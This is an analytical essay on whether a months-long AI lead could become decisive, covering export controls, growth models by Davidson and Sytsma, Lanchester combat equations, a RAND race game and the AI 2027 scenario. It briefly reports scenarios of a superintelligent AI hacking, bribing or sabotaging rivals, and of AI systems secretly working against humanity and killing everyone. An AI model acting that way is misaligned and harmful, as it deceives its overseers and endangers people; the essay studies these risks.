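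Early reports suggest that the tighter rules had some effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had allegedly delayed new models because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now had spare capacity. Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag could grow from 3–6 months to as many as 9, but doesn't explain how it arrived at 9. Chinese companies will keep releasing models they trained before the rules were tightened, so test scores may not show the full effect until well into 2027.

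### Do the controls help China build its own chips?

Critics argue that export controls help the Chinese chip industry, which they are meant to hold back. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to switch to Huawei's, which are worse and would require it to rewrite software made for Nvidia's hardware. If it can't buy from Nvidia, it has to switch, and Huawei gains customers, income and experience. DeepSeek is already moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's. Lea attributes China's recent progress partly to researchers who adapt their models to domestic chips, and he doubts that American supremacy in AI is sustainable in the long run.

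Anthropic replies that China was spending heavily on its own chips years before the controls began, and still can't make enough good ones. It quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. That is strong evidence that the shortage is hurting China now, but an executive who wants to buy American chips has a reason to play down the harm that imports would do to Chinese chipmakers. Anthropic also suggests that the people in China who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, though Lea, a Western analyst, raises similar doubts.

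Both sides could be right, over different periods. Huawei's computing power is projected to be 2% of Nvidia's in 2027. Even if that share doubled every year, Huawei would need more than five years to match Nvidia. China doesn't need to match Nvidia to build good models, and the controls may help it make enough chips for them sooner. But if the United States wanted to use an AI lead around 2028, a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s would come too late to prevent that. If the United States needed the lead to last while it built thousands of missile interceptors, the controls might eventually help China catch up.

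## Two economic models of a lead that keeps growing

An earlier section showed that if a fully automated economy doubled its output every year, a two-year head start would give the leader four times its rival's production, and the ratio would stay at four. Two researchers have studied when the ratio might keep rising instead. Tom Davidson published an argument based on a simple growth equation in 2025, and Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, published a simulation in February 2026. In both models, a modest lead can grow until the follower hardly matters economically if the follower copies the leader's technology too slowly.

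### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, one that is eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson argues that AGI and robots could end this stability. An economy could then manufacture its own workers, as in Binder's industrial explosion, but Davidson expects growth to speed up as the economy gets bigger. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

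His equation for a country's output at time *t* is

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is the output it starts with and k sets the overall speed. An economy that follows this equation has a growth rate of kY, so one that is twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows what happens to a leader that starts with an output of 1 and a follower that starts with 0.5.

| kt | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share |
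|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101 | 99% |

At kt = 1 the leader's output would be infinite, while the follower's would only have doubled. Real growth would reach physical limits before that point, so the leader's final advantage depends on how far it can grow before reaching them.

The equation also assumes very strong acceleration, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If each doubling took only 13% less time than the last, the gap would still widen, but the leader would need far more growth to get the same advantage. After growing tenfold, it would be 2.9 times as large as the follower, not 11 times. It would have to grow a thousandfold to become ten times as large as the follower.

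Davidson's example gives the leader a bigger economy, but an AI lead is mainly a head start in time. The same equation also gives the effect of a head start. Suppose two economies begin at the same size, the first doubling takes a year, and the leader starts growing six months before the follower. When the leader has grown tenfold, its output is 3.5 times the follower's, and the ratio is still rising. If the doubling time were always a year, the ratio would stay at 1.4 once both were growing.

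### Why a leader would need half the world

The equation assumes that each country grows alone. Davidson points out that when countries trade, the trading bloc grows as a unit. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output. If all other countries traded freely with each other and had the same AI, they would form a bloc three times as large. By the time that bloc had grown tenfold, America's share of world output would have fallen below 5%. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can cut off the others and outgrow them.

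He thinks the United States could reach this level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. That figure is about right if American output rises eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from one-third of it to eight-thirds, although the share itself cannot rise eightfold from 25%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. China could also pass half if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up.

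No country makes everything it needs, however. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for making advanced chips, and a United States that stopped trading would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but thinks a leader might do it anyway. In his example, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third, which leaves the United States with more than half of a smaller total. If output was doubling at least once a year, it would soon recover. The United States could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that let it outgrow the others.

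His example depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output. Suppose the United States has 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of it, while the other countries keep trading with one another and lose only a third of theirs. The American share then drops to 43%, and the rest of the world is on course to outgrow the United States. A leader with only slightly more than half of world output would be taking a serious risk.

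### Copying as the main obstacle

Davidson finds the third objection, that followers can copy, fairly convincing. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. In his equation, copying would have to supply half of the follower's growth to keep a 2-to-1 lead from widening, and 91% to hold an 11-to-1 lead steady. Copying is therefore more likely to keep the gap from widening while the follower is still close behind.

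Davidson also expects new industries to spread abroad because most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are outside the United States. AGI would give American companies plenty of cheap cognitive labor, and American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers. In Germany, for example, AI would show workers how to build robots in existing factories, and those robots would build the next generation there too. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI.

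To prevent this, the American government would have to block profitable sales by American companies, which might then lose the customers to Chinese companies. Davidson thinks this would take a large, coordinated effort that conflicts with many American values. It might happen if a small group seized power with the help of obedient AI systems. He thinks the United States and its allies would be more likely to extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Chinese companies have partly evaded the existing controls by smuggling and renting chips, and a ban that also covered AI services, robots and designs would be harder to enforce.

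Part of an alliance could later outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to take part. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold an alliance together, and that a single country would avoid this problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output and deliberately tried to stop its technology from spreading. He is "pretty unsure" whether copying would keep the United States or an American-led bloc below 90%. A leader that did reach 90% might make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Otherwise, he says, the leader would eventually run out of new technology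 to invent and the others would catch up.

### Could a small state do it with a six-month lead?

Kokotajlo thinks a much smaller actor could outgrow the world. In an exchange with Davidson, part of which is in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he said that China or "maybe even Israel" could do it with a six-month lead, if AI progress were as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote, and there were no war or trade embargo.

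In Kokotajlo's example, Israel has superintelligence and the United States is six months away from it. Israel sells software, medicines, films and consulting abroad and spends the income on minerals and other materials. It converts its factories to make cheap robots, which help build better factories. By the time American companies start converting theirs, Israel is making advanced robots and weapons in large numbers. Kokotajlo calls this an unlikely starting point. He first imagined Israel with 5% of the world's computing power and the United States with more than ten times as much, but dropped that version because the United States would catch up too quickly.

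Under Davidson's equation, a small state has no chance of catching up, because growth depends on the size of the economy. If the larger economy would double in its first year and the smaller one is a fiftieth of its size, the smaller one needs a 98-year head start to catch up. Kokotajlo must therefore assume that growth depends mostly on the quality of a state's AI, and that the state can buy whatever else it needs abroad. Even then, a state with a fiftieth of its rival's output would have to double that output about every 32 days to match its rival within six months.

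Davidson agreed that a state would win if it owned more than half of the world's physical capital, such as machines and factories, within six months of the end of its software intelligence explosion. But he doubted that capital could double faster than every three months that early. At that rate, the small state's capital would only quadruple in six months and would still be less than a tenth of its rival's.

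He also thought that companies with scarce skills could demand a large share of the gains. ASML and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, could wait six months and deal with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader. Davidson answered that ASML keeps important data offline and in its employees' heads. Going to its suppliers would take many months, he said, because ASML's factories contain years of the suppliers' output.

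Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader could sabotage other AI projects and so turn a six-month lead into one of years. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligent leader to find a way to do this within about three months, perhaps with a weapon or a political manoeuvre. Sabotage would make the lead much more dangerous, but it is an attack, and a nuclear-armed rival might respond to it as one. Kokotajlo also says that Israel would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space to keep the others from catching up. So his economic route to dominance still requires the leader to overcome its rivals' armed forces unless it can reach space first.

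Davidson did a similar calculation for a single company. If it had $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month to exceed the rest of the world's $400 trillion. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, so he bet against the company. In the comments he raised its chances, because what matters is how fast robots can multiply after the software explosion, when the AI is much better. He would still bet against the company, but now thinks its most plausible path starts with about $250 billion, a six-month lead and robots that double every month, then faster. To pass $400 trillion in those six months, its capital would have to double every 17 days on average.

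### Sytsma's three gaps

Davidson's equation describes each economy by its output alone. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, instead follows three gaps between a leading and a following bloc:

- x, the technology gap, is how much better the leader's AI is.
- z, the deployment gap, is how much more the leader uses AI in its economy.
- h, the hardware gap, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and energy.

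He measures all of them in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the two sides are equal, 0.69 means that the leader is twice as far along, and 4.6 means a hundredfold advantage. Each gap changes according to its own equation:

dx/dt = φ + λ_x x + β × (the smaller of z and h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ_z z − τ × (z − h, if z is larger than h)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ_h h

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ and ψ) is a temporary advantage the leader gets from an outside cause, such as better laboratories or more favorable regulation. The three λ terms measure how an existing gap affects its own growth. If λ_x is negative, copying closes the technology gap. At −0.14, for example, half the gap disappears in about five years. If λ_x is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, as in an intelligence explosion.

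The other terms connect the gaps. The leader learns from using AI, so wider use improves its technology at a rate set by β. Better technology leads to wider use at a rate set by ρ. If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, τ slows the expansion. The leader also spends part of its extra income on hardware, at a rate set by μ.

That income gap, y, combines technology, deployment and ordinary capital. Sytsma gives capital a weight of 0.3, about its share of income in rich countries. He runs the model once with investment that responds immediately to higher productivity and once with a slow response. In the fast version, when capital costs the same in both blocs and there is enough hardware, the income gap is x + z. He assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, so a shortage of people never limits growth.

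### When the gaps keep widening

After the temporary advantage fades, the gaps either shrink to zero or grow. If hardware is plentiful, they grow when either of these conditions is true:

λ_x + λ_z > 0, or βρ > λ_x λ_z.

The first condition holds when technology reinforces itself strongly enough to outweigh the forces that close the deployment gap. The second condition can hold even if copying steadily erodes the technology gap. Suppose λ_x is −0.15 and λ_z is −0.20, so their product is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is larger, so the gaps widen. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, because using AI improves it and improving it leads to more use.

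When hardware is scarce, the second condition becomes

βμ > λ_x (λ_h + μ).

The leader now stays ahead by spending its extra income on chips and data centres, which let it use more AI and learn from it. With λ_x at −0.15, λ_h at −0.25 and μ at 0.05, the gaps widen if β is above 0.6. A hardware shortage can thus protect the leader, although it slows the leader at first.

A gap can keep widening but do so too slowly to be dangerous. In the flywheel example, the gap, measured in logarithms, takes about 26 years to double, so a leader with 20% better technology would have 44% better technology after that time. Sytsma therefore separately counts the runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to reach that ratio. If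 the leader then spent 10% of its income on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match one year of that spending.

### What the simulation found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. For β and ρ, the range was 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow it. The leader's temporary advantage lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

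Unlike the clock-time lead in earlier sections, the 24 months here is how long the leader has an outside advantage. During that time, each gap widens by between 0 and 1 a year. Before any feedback, an average advantage of 0.5 a year would put the leader about 13% ahead in each area after three months and make it about 2.7 times as good after 24 months.

| Length of the temporary advantage | Runs in which the gaps close (fast / slow investment) | Runs that reach a 100-fold income gap (fast / slow investment) |
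|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

About a fifth of the runs converge however long the advantage lasts, because the conditions above do not include the length or size of the initial lead. A longer lead only starts the feedback from a larger gap, so the leader reaches a given advantage sooner. Lengthening the lead from three months to 24 raises the share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap by 16 to 20 percentage points.

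In the remaining runs, 28% of the total, the gap widens but stays below 100-fold. After 20 years, the leader in these runs is on average only about 30% richer than the follower. Calling all divergence "dominance" would therefore exaggerate the result.

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942, or 96%, have self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ_x). In the other 82, the leader pulls ahead mainly by reinvesting its income in hardware (80 runs) or through the development flywheel (two runs). Flywheels are rare because the leader usually runs short of hardware as it expands. In a shorter essay with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that the median run with self-reinforcing technology takes about ten years to reach the 100-fold gap, although some take only three. Runs without it take about 14.5 years.

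### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma then tested two policies that the follower could adopt when the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's supply of advanced chips and other inputs, which slows the leader's research and hardware expansion. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit the leader's sales in other countries. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold until year 20 in runs where it would otherwise have reached that level.

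| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology? | Weak version | Medium version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Yes | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial | No | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Containment | No | 10% | 15% | 19% |

Denial works well when the leader depends on reinvesting its income, but badly when its technology reinforces itself. Where strong denial fails against self-reinforcing technology, it delays the 100-fold gap by only about 1.3 years. If the follower starts early, strong denial succeeds in about a quarter of the runs with self-reinforcing technology. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully.

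Part of this pattern comes from how he represents the policies. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, so it can remove self-reinforcement only when λ_x starts below 0.06. λ_x can be as high as 0.50, and only 12% of the positive values he draws are below 0.06. A policy that disrupted the leader's research more severely would do better. The figures for runs without self-reinforcing technology come from only about 80 cases, so they are rough.

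It is also unclear whether the follower could carry out a denial policy. If the United States is ahead, China can't cut off the supply of American-designed chips, although it might restrict other inputs. If China were ahead, the United States would already have many of the necessary controls.

### How much depends on one range

The simulation's results depend heavily on the range for λ_x. Sytsma draws it evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so it is positive in about 62% of runs. In those runs the gaps are certain to widen, whatever other values are drawn, because λ_z is always negative, which makes λ_x λ_z negative, while βρ is never negative. The condition for scarce hardware gives the same result. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that positive values automatically meet the flywheel condition.

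The share of runs that converge can also be roughly estimated from the ranges. When λ_x is negative, the condition for scarce hardware leads to convergence in a little over half of cases, or about 20% of all runs, which is close to the simulation's result. The 20% therefore reflects the ranges Sytsma chose and is not a forecast of how often real AI leads would fade. He chose wide ranges to find out which mechanisms matter, and he warns readers not to treat the results as predictions.

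The lower end of the range comes from evidence on how quickly research loses its value. The upper end comes from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress. Sytsma starts with software that doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms, and supposes that automation makes progress four times as fast. He counts half of software progress as an improvement in the leader's technology and assumes that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after copying:

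0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53,

which he rounds down to 0.50. He supports the half with research that attributes 40% to 60% of recent AI progress to algorithms, but gives no evidence for the quarter. The next table recalculates the results for smaller shares. The last column shows how long self-reinforcement alone would take, at the upper end of the range, to turn a twofold technology lead into a hundredfold one.

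| Share of the speed-up that stays with the leader | Highest λ_x | Runs with self-reinforcing technology | Runs that converge (rough estimate) | Years from twofold to hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Sytsma's assumption) | 0.50 | 62% | 20% | 4 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 41% | 31% | 9 |
| 5% | 0.105 | 26% | 39% | 18 |
| None | 0 | None | 53% | Never |

If a tenth of the speed-up stays with the leader instead of a quarter, most runs still diverge. But the share that reaches a 100-fold gap would probably fall by more than the share that diverges, because a small positive λ_x takes a long time to have much effect. Sytsma's result therefore depends more on the extent of copying, which is debated in the last two sections, than on the length of the initial lead.

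The calculation behind the upper end also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research, and Sytsma applies the result for all 20 years. But a follower seven months behind would get automated research about seven months later, and its progress would speed up too. The lead in months would then grow only if the follower moved more slowly through the same stages, for example because it had fewer chips. A value of 0.50 for two decades means that the follower never gets AI that can do the research, or never uses it nearly as well as the leader.

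Another problem is that Sytsma's calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, about 0.53 a year, but his equation multiplies that number, λ_x, by the size of the existing gap. When the gap is 100-fold, or 4.6 in natural logarithms, the equation widens it 4.6 times as fast as the calculation suggests. If the leader pulled away at a constant 0.53 a year, a twofold technology lead would take about seven and a half years to become hundredfold, not four. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, it would take almost 19 years.

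Growth in proportion to the gap also produces impossible results over long periods. With λ_x at 0.50 and no other effects, a twofold technology lead becomes a 168-fold lead after four years and a number with more than 6,600 digits after 20. Sytsma suggests that followers might copy faster as the gap grew, in which case the gap would become very large and then stop growing. That seems more realistic, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy. But the gap might stop widening before it reached 100-fold, and the model can't show whether it would.

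### What economic dominance is worth against nuclear weapons

Sytsma writes that calling an economic advantage decisive is "not a claim about coercive dominance", and that turning such an advantage into military power depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices. His model has no alliances and no third countries that might help the follower. He also assumes that the leader's AI does what its operators want.

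Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment raised the same issue with Davidson in an exchange posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The American economy is already 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, he wrote, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Sytsma's 100-fold gap is a tenth of the American economic lead over North Korea.

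Davidson had set military questions aside, and he thanked Winter-Levy for the objection. The main reply in the discussion is that a country with such a large economic lead would also be far ahead in technology, and would eventually be able to remove its rival's second-strike force. It might also move so much of its industry into space that a nuclear attack on the Earth could no longer cripple it. The American lead over North Korea doesn't rule this out, because the United States has not had superhuman AI to spend its money on.

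The leader could also use its wealth in a more ordinary way, by outspending the follower. If it were 100 times as rich and spent 20% of its income on defeating the follower's nuclear weapons, while the follower spent 2% on protecting them, the leader would be spending 1,000 times as much. It could then afford dozens of interceptors for each warhead, or enough sensors to fill the oceans, even if hiding and decoys were much cheaper than finding and shooting. But it still would not know in advance whether a strike would work.

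The economic route also takes longer than the leads most people have in mind. The median run in Sytsma's simulation takes about ten years to reach a 100-fold gap, even with self-reinforcing technology. At a fivefold gap, the follower in his model can only change its economic policy. A real follower could also build more missiles and submarines, sabotage data centres or threaten war while it was still rich enough.

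## Combat equations, strategic games and scenarios, and how all the models compare

An economic lead helps in a war only if it gives a state more weapons or better ones. During the First World War the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how much the number and quality of weapons each add to a force's fighting strength. Military analysts still use them, and recent writers have applied them to drones and AI.

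### Numbers against quality

MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains the equations with two forces, Red and Green. R and G are the numbers of units each side has left, and r and g are the numbers of enemy units that one unit destroys in a given time. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, then

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that

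rR² − gG²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, only Green can be wiped out. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its numbers, which is why analysts call this the square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to get through.

The linear law applies when units fire into an area without aiming at particular targets, as artillery often does. A larger force in the same area takes more hits, which cancels one of the two benefits of numbers, so strength is effectiveness times numbers rather than effectiveness times numbers squared.

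Suppose 100 Green machines face 300 Red ones. To match Red, each Green machine must be 9 times as effective as a Red one under the square law (3² = 9) and 3 times as effective under the linear law. But matched forces destroy each other, and a decisive military advantage requires losses the leader would accept. If a share s of Green's force is to survive, each Green machine must be 9/(1 − s²) times as effective as a Red one under the square law and 3/(1 − s) times as effective under the linear law.

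| Share of Green's force that survives | Effectiveness needed, square law | Effectiveness needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 times | 3 times |
| 50% | 12 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 47 times | 30 times |

A leader whose AI made its machines nine times as effective could therefore lose its whole force to a rival with three times as many. ScienceBlog illustrates RAND's analysis with 300 advanced robotic fighters, each able to shoot down nine enemy aircraft for every one lost, against 950 cheaper drones. Under the square law, the drones win with about 304 left. The fighters destroy about 646 drones, or just over two each, because the nine-to-one ratio holds only when the two sides have equal numbers.

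### When numbers count for less

An outnumbered force does better if it can fight the enemy in parts. MacKay shows that, under the square law, splitting a force into N equal groups that fight one at a time divides its strength by N. If Green could meet the 300 Red machines in three groups of 100, it would need three times Red's effectiveness instead of nine. AI that helped the leader concentrate its forces faster than its rival could therefore help as much as making its weapons three times as effective. The rival would use its own AI to try to prevent this, and it may not need the best AI to keep its forces together.

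A small, advanced force may also do well at the start of a battle against a much larger one, because it finds targets everywhere while most of the enemy can't fire at it. MacKay shows that the advanced force can win the early stages if it is strong enough by the linear law. Later, as the numbers even out, the square law may apply instead, and the advanced force may lose.

Real battles fit the square law poorly. Researchers have tested it on Kursk, the Ardennes and other battles, and found that the best-fitting equations vary enormously with the battle and with how the researchers count forces. MacKay isn't surprised, because the law describes constant, tactically blind slaughter, and nobody is likely to keep accurate records of that. One analysis he cites, of a range of battles, implies that strength grows with numbers to the power of 0.7. A force outnumbered three to one would then need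 only a little over twice the effectiveness to match its opponent (3^0.7 ≈ 2.2).

Horwood, MacKay and Price examined data from several air campaigns and found that air combat doesn't follow the square law either. The relationship between numbers and losses differed for attackers and defenders. This weakens RAND's case for quantity, which rests partly on applying the square law to German jets and American propeller fighters in 1945.

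The basic equations also leave out terrain, morale, training, supply and reinforcements. They hold each side's effectiveness constant, so neither side can learn from the other. Biddle's simulations of a Gulf War battle show how much the equations can miss by leaving out skill. Using the equations requires an estimate of the leader's advantage in effectiveness, but nobody knows whether six months of AI progress would multiply a drone's effectiveness by 1.2 or by 20.

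### Salvos and drone swarms

Lanchester assumed that both sides fire continuously. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that cheap drones behave more like missiles, which arrive in salvos and which the defender can intercept. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, developed equations for this kind of fighting. In their basic form,

ships lost = (aA − zB) / w,

where A is the number of attacking ships and a the number of accurate missiles each fires. B is the number of defending ships, z the number of missiles each can stop, and w the number of hits that put a ship out of action.

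Suppose ten ships can each stop three missiles, and two hits destroy a ship. A salvo of 30 missiles does no damage, 40 missiles destroy five ships, and 50 destroy all ten. If better AI let each ship stop five missiles, the fleet would survive a salvo of 50 without losses, but a salvo of 70 would still destroy it. A small technical lead can thus be decisive when the size of the salvo is close to the number of missiles the fleet can stop, but it makes very little difference otherwise.

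Cheap drones make it easier to afford the extra shots. Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin anti-tank missile would buy more than 130 small piloted drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the drones give 13 times the effect for the same money. He concludes that armies must spread out wherever enemy drones can reach them, as Hughes's equations suggest, and concentrate for an assault only after they have suppressed the drones. The square law applies only in that short period. *Modeling drone swarms with a PDE extension of Lanchester's laws* (Randow, Allaire and Mastroberardino, 2026) combines parts of both situations. Its equations also track the drones' positions as a swarm crosses a layered defence that includes interceptor drones.

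*Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley 2026) summarises an article in the Chinese military's newspaper that draws on the square law to propose winning with large swarms of cheap drones. The article's writers accept that morale, command and training also matter and are hard to quantify, but they think drones reduce the problem because they don't get tired or frightened. Their plan depends on mass-producing drones cheaply and getting them to the front, so it would suit a follower that can outproduce the leader.

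### RAND's model of the race to AGI

Combat equations start after two states have decided to fight. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, instead model how two countries decide whether to race. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less attention to safety. The choice depends on four quantities:

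- A is what the country that gets AGI first receives, including the benefits of using it.
- B is what the other country receives, as AGI spreads to it.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, from misuse, loss of control over the AI or instability between great powers.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace gets AGI first when its rival accelerates. It is below 50%.

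If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival accelerates, the country should accelerate too, however large c is, because it will bear that cost anyway. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating is better only when

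(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this is true, each country races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. When c is larger, the countries face a coordination game, in which it makes sense for each to hold back if it expects the other to.

The result depends heavily on A − B, the first-mover advantage, which depends on how long the countries expect the lead to last. Suppose each month of having AGI alone is worth 5 units, x is 30% and c is 10. A six-month lead makes A − B equal to 30, so accelerating gains a country 6 units but loses it 10. A three-year lead makes A − B equal to 180, and the gain of 36 is well above the loss. But if both countries believe that a six-month lead would be decisive and value it at 500, the gain is 100 and they race even for a six-month lead.

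Restraint is fragile even when the loss outweighs the gain. In the first example, a country should hold back only if it thinks its rival is less than 40% likely to accelerate (1 − 6/10). Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise ways for the United States and China to verify what the other is doing.

They also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. If p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and each country sticks to one pace, mutual restraint is stable when

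((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

C is what a country earns per round when both hold back, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. In the three-year example, the gain from accelerating exceeds the cost by 26. If the chance of AGI is 5% a round, C has to exceed F by only about 1.4. If the chance is 50%, C has to exceed F by 26. Restraint is therefore much harder when countries believe AGI is close. Even the smaller requirement may be unrealistic, because a country that develops AI faster will usually earn more from it before AGI arrives.

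The countries could also agree to hold back until one cheats, after which both would accelerate permanently. If AGI is far enough away, this works as long as each country does better per round when both hold back than when both race, which is a much easier condition to meet. But it requires each country to notice when the other cheats.

The model leaves out the lead one country already has. Both countries start with equal chances, exactly one of them gets AGI, and accelerating changes who gets it but not how soon. They also agree about the risks and benefits. Abraham and colleagues list most of these simplifications and note that a large second-mover advantage, in which the follower benefits from the leader's work, would change the game. The study helps explain why a belief in decisive leads is dangerous, but the size of the first-mover advantage is an assumption, so the study is not evidence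 that the belief is correct.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) questions whether accidents would harm both countries equally. Jackson expects accidents involving AI to become common, so a country that manages them better could overtake one that got advanced AI first. Suppose AI is worth 100 units a month to each country, the leader loses 30 of them to accidents and the follower loses 20, and the follower starts six months later. The follower's total net benefit passes the leader's 48 months after the leader started. That could matter in a long economic competition, but it would come too late if the leader had gained a decisive military advantage by then.

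### What officials did when they thought a lead would last

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants advise the US president during an imagined crisis, with someone playing the national security adviser. RAND ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

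Participants' choices depended on how valuable they thought a first-mover advantage would be. Those who expected one wanted a response so aggressive that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants often proposed helping American companies with investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

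These choices fit the race model well. People who thought A − B was large wanted to accelerate, and people who thought c was large wanted to cooperate. But the model assumes that both countries see the stakes the same way, and here even advisers to the same president disagreed about them. They also disagreed about what AGI was, which affected how much time they thought they had.

The exercises can't show that beliefs about the lead caused these choices. Participants who already favoured a tough policy towards China may have been more likely to believe that falling behind would be disastrous. A real president would also face more pressure when making this judgement, probably from a company with an interest in the answer.

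### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how an American company automates its research. In mid-2026 its main Chinese rival is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government concentrates much of it in a single project. Early in 2027 its spies steal the weights of an American model that can triple the pace of algorithmic research.

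The theft and the pooled chips keep China close, but the American company's research keeps speeding up. In early 2026, AI makes the company's algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. By September 2027, its AI makes about a year's worth of progress every week, and the Chinese project is only about two months behind.

In this extreme example, the lead shrinks in months but grows in capability. At 1.5 times the normal speed, a six-month lead equals nine months of ordinary progress. At a year of progress per week, a two-month lead equals more than eight years, although the company has not yet worked at that speed for two full months.

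American officials in the story worry that a six-month lead in AI could make hacking powerful enough to leave an opponent blind and defenceless, and that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. But the United States does not conquer China by force in either of the scenario's two endings. In both, the two countries' AI systems negotiate a deal. In one ending, those systems are secretly working against humanity and later kill everyone, so the leading country gains nothing from its lead.

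When the forecasters checked their predictions for 2025, they estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the events the scenario places in the 32 months from its publication to the end of 2027 would take about 49 months, until roughly the middle of 2029. The forecasters have revised their forecasts more than once, so the scenario's dates are less useful than the mechanism it describes.

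### How the models compare

The models give different results for a six-month lead partly because they define it differently. In Sytsma's simulation, for example, six months is how long the leader benefits from an outside advantage, while in Binder's it is how much earlier the leader's economy starts to double. The results also depend on the speed of AI progress, which is an assumption in most of the models.

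A larger problem is that the models that track time mostly leave out nuclear weapons. Calculations of a disarming strike include them but don't track time, so they can't show how many months of AI progress it would take to raise the success rate per warhead from 95% to 99.8%. *AI 2027* covers both in a story, but doesn't calculate whether a strike would succeed. No model in the table connects months of AI lead to the chance of destroying a second-strike force.

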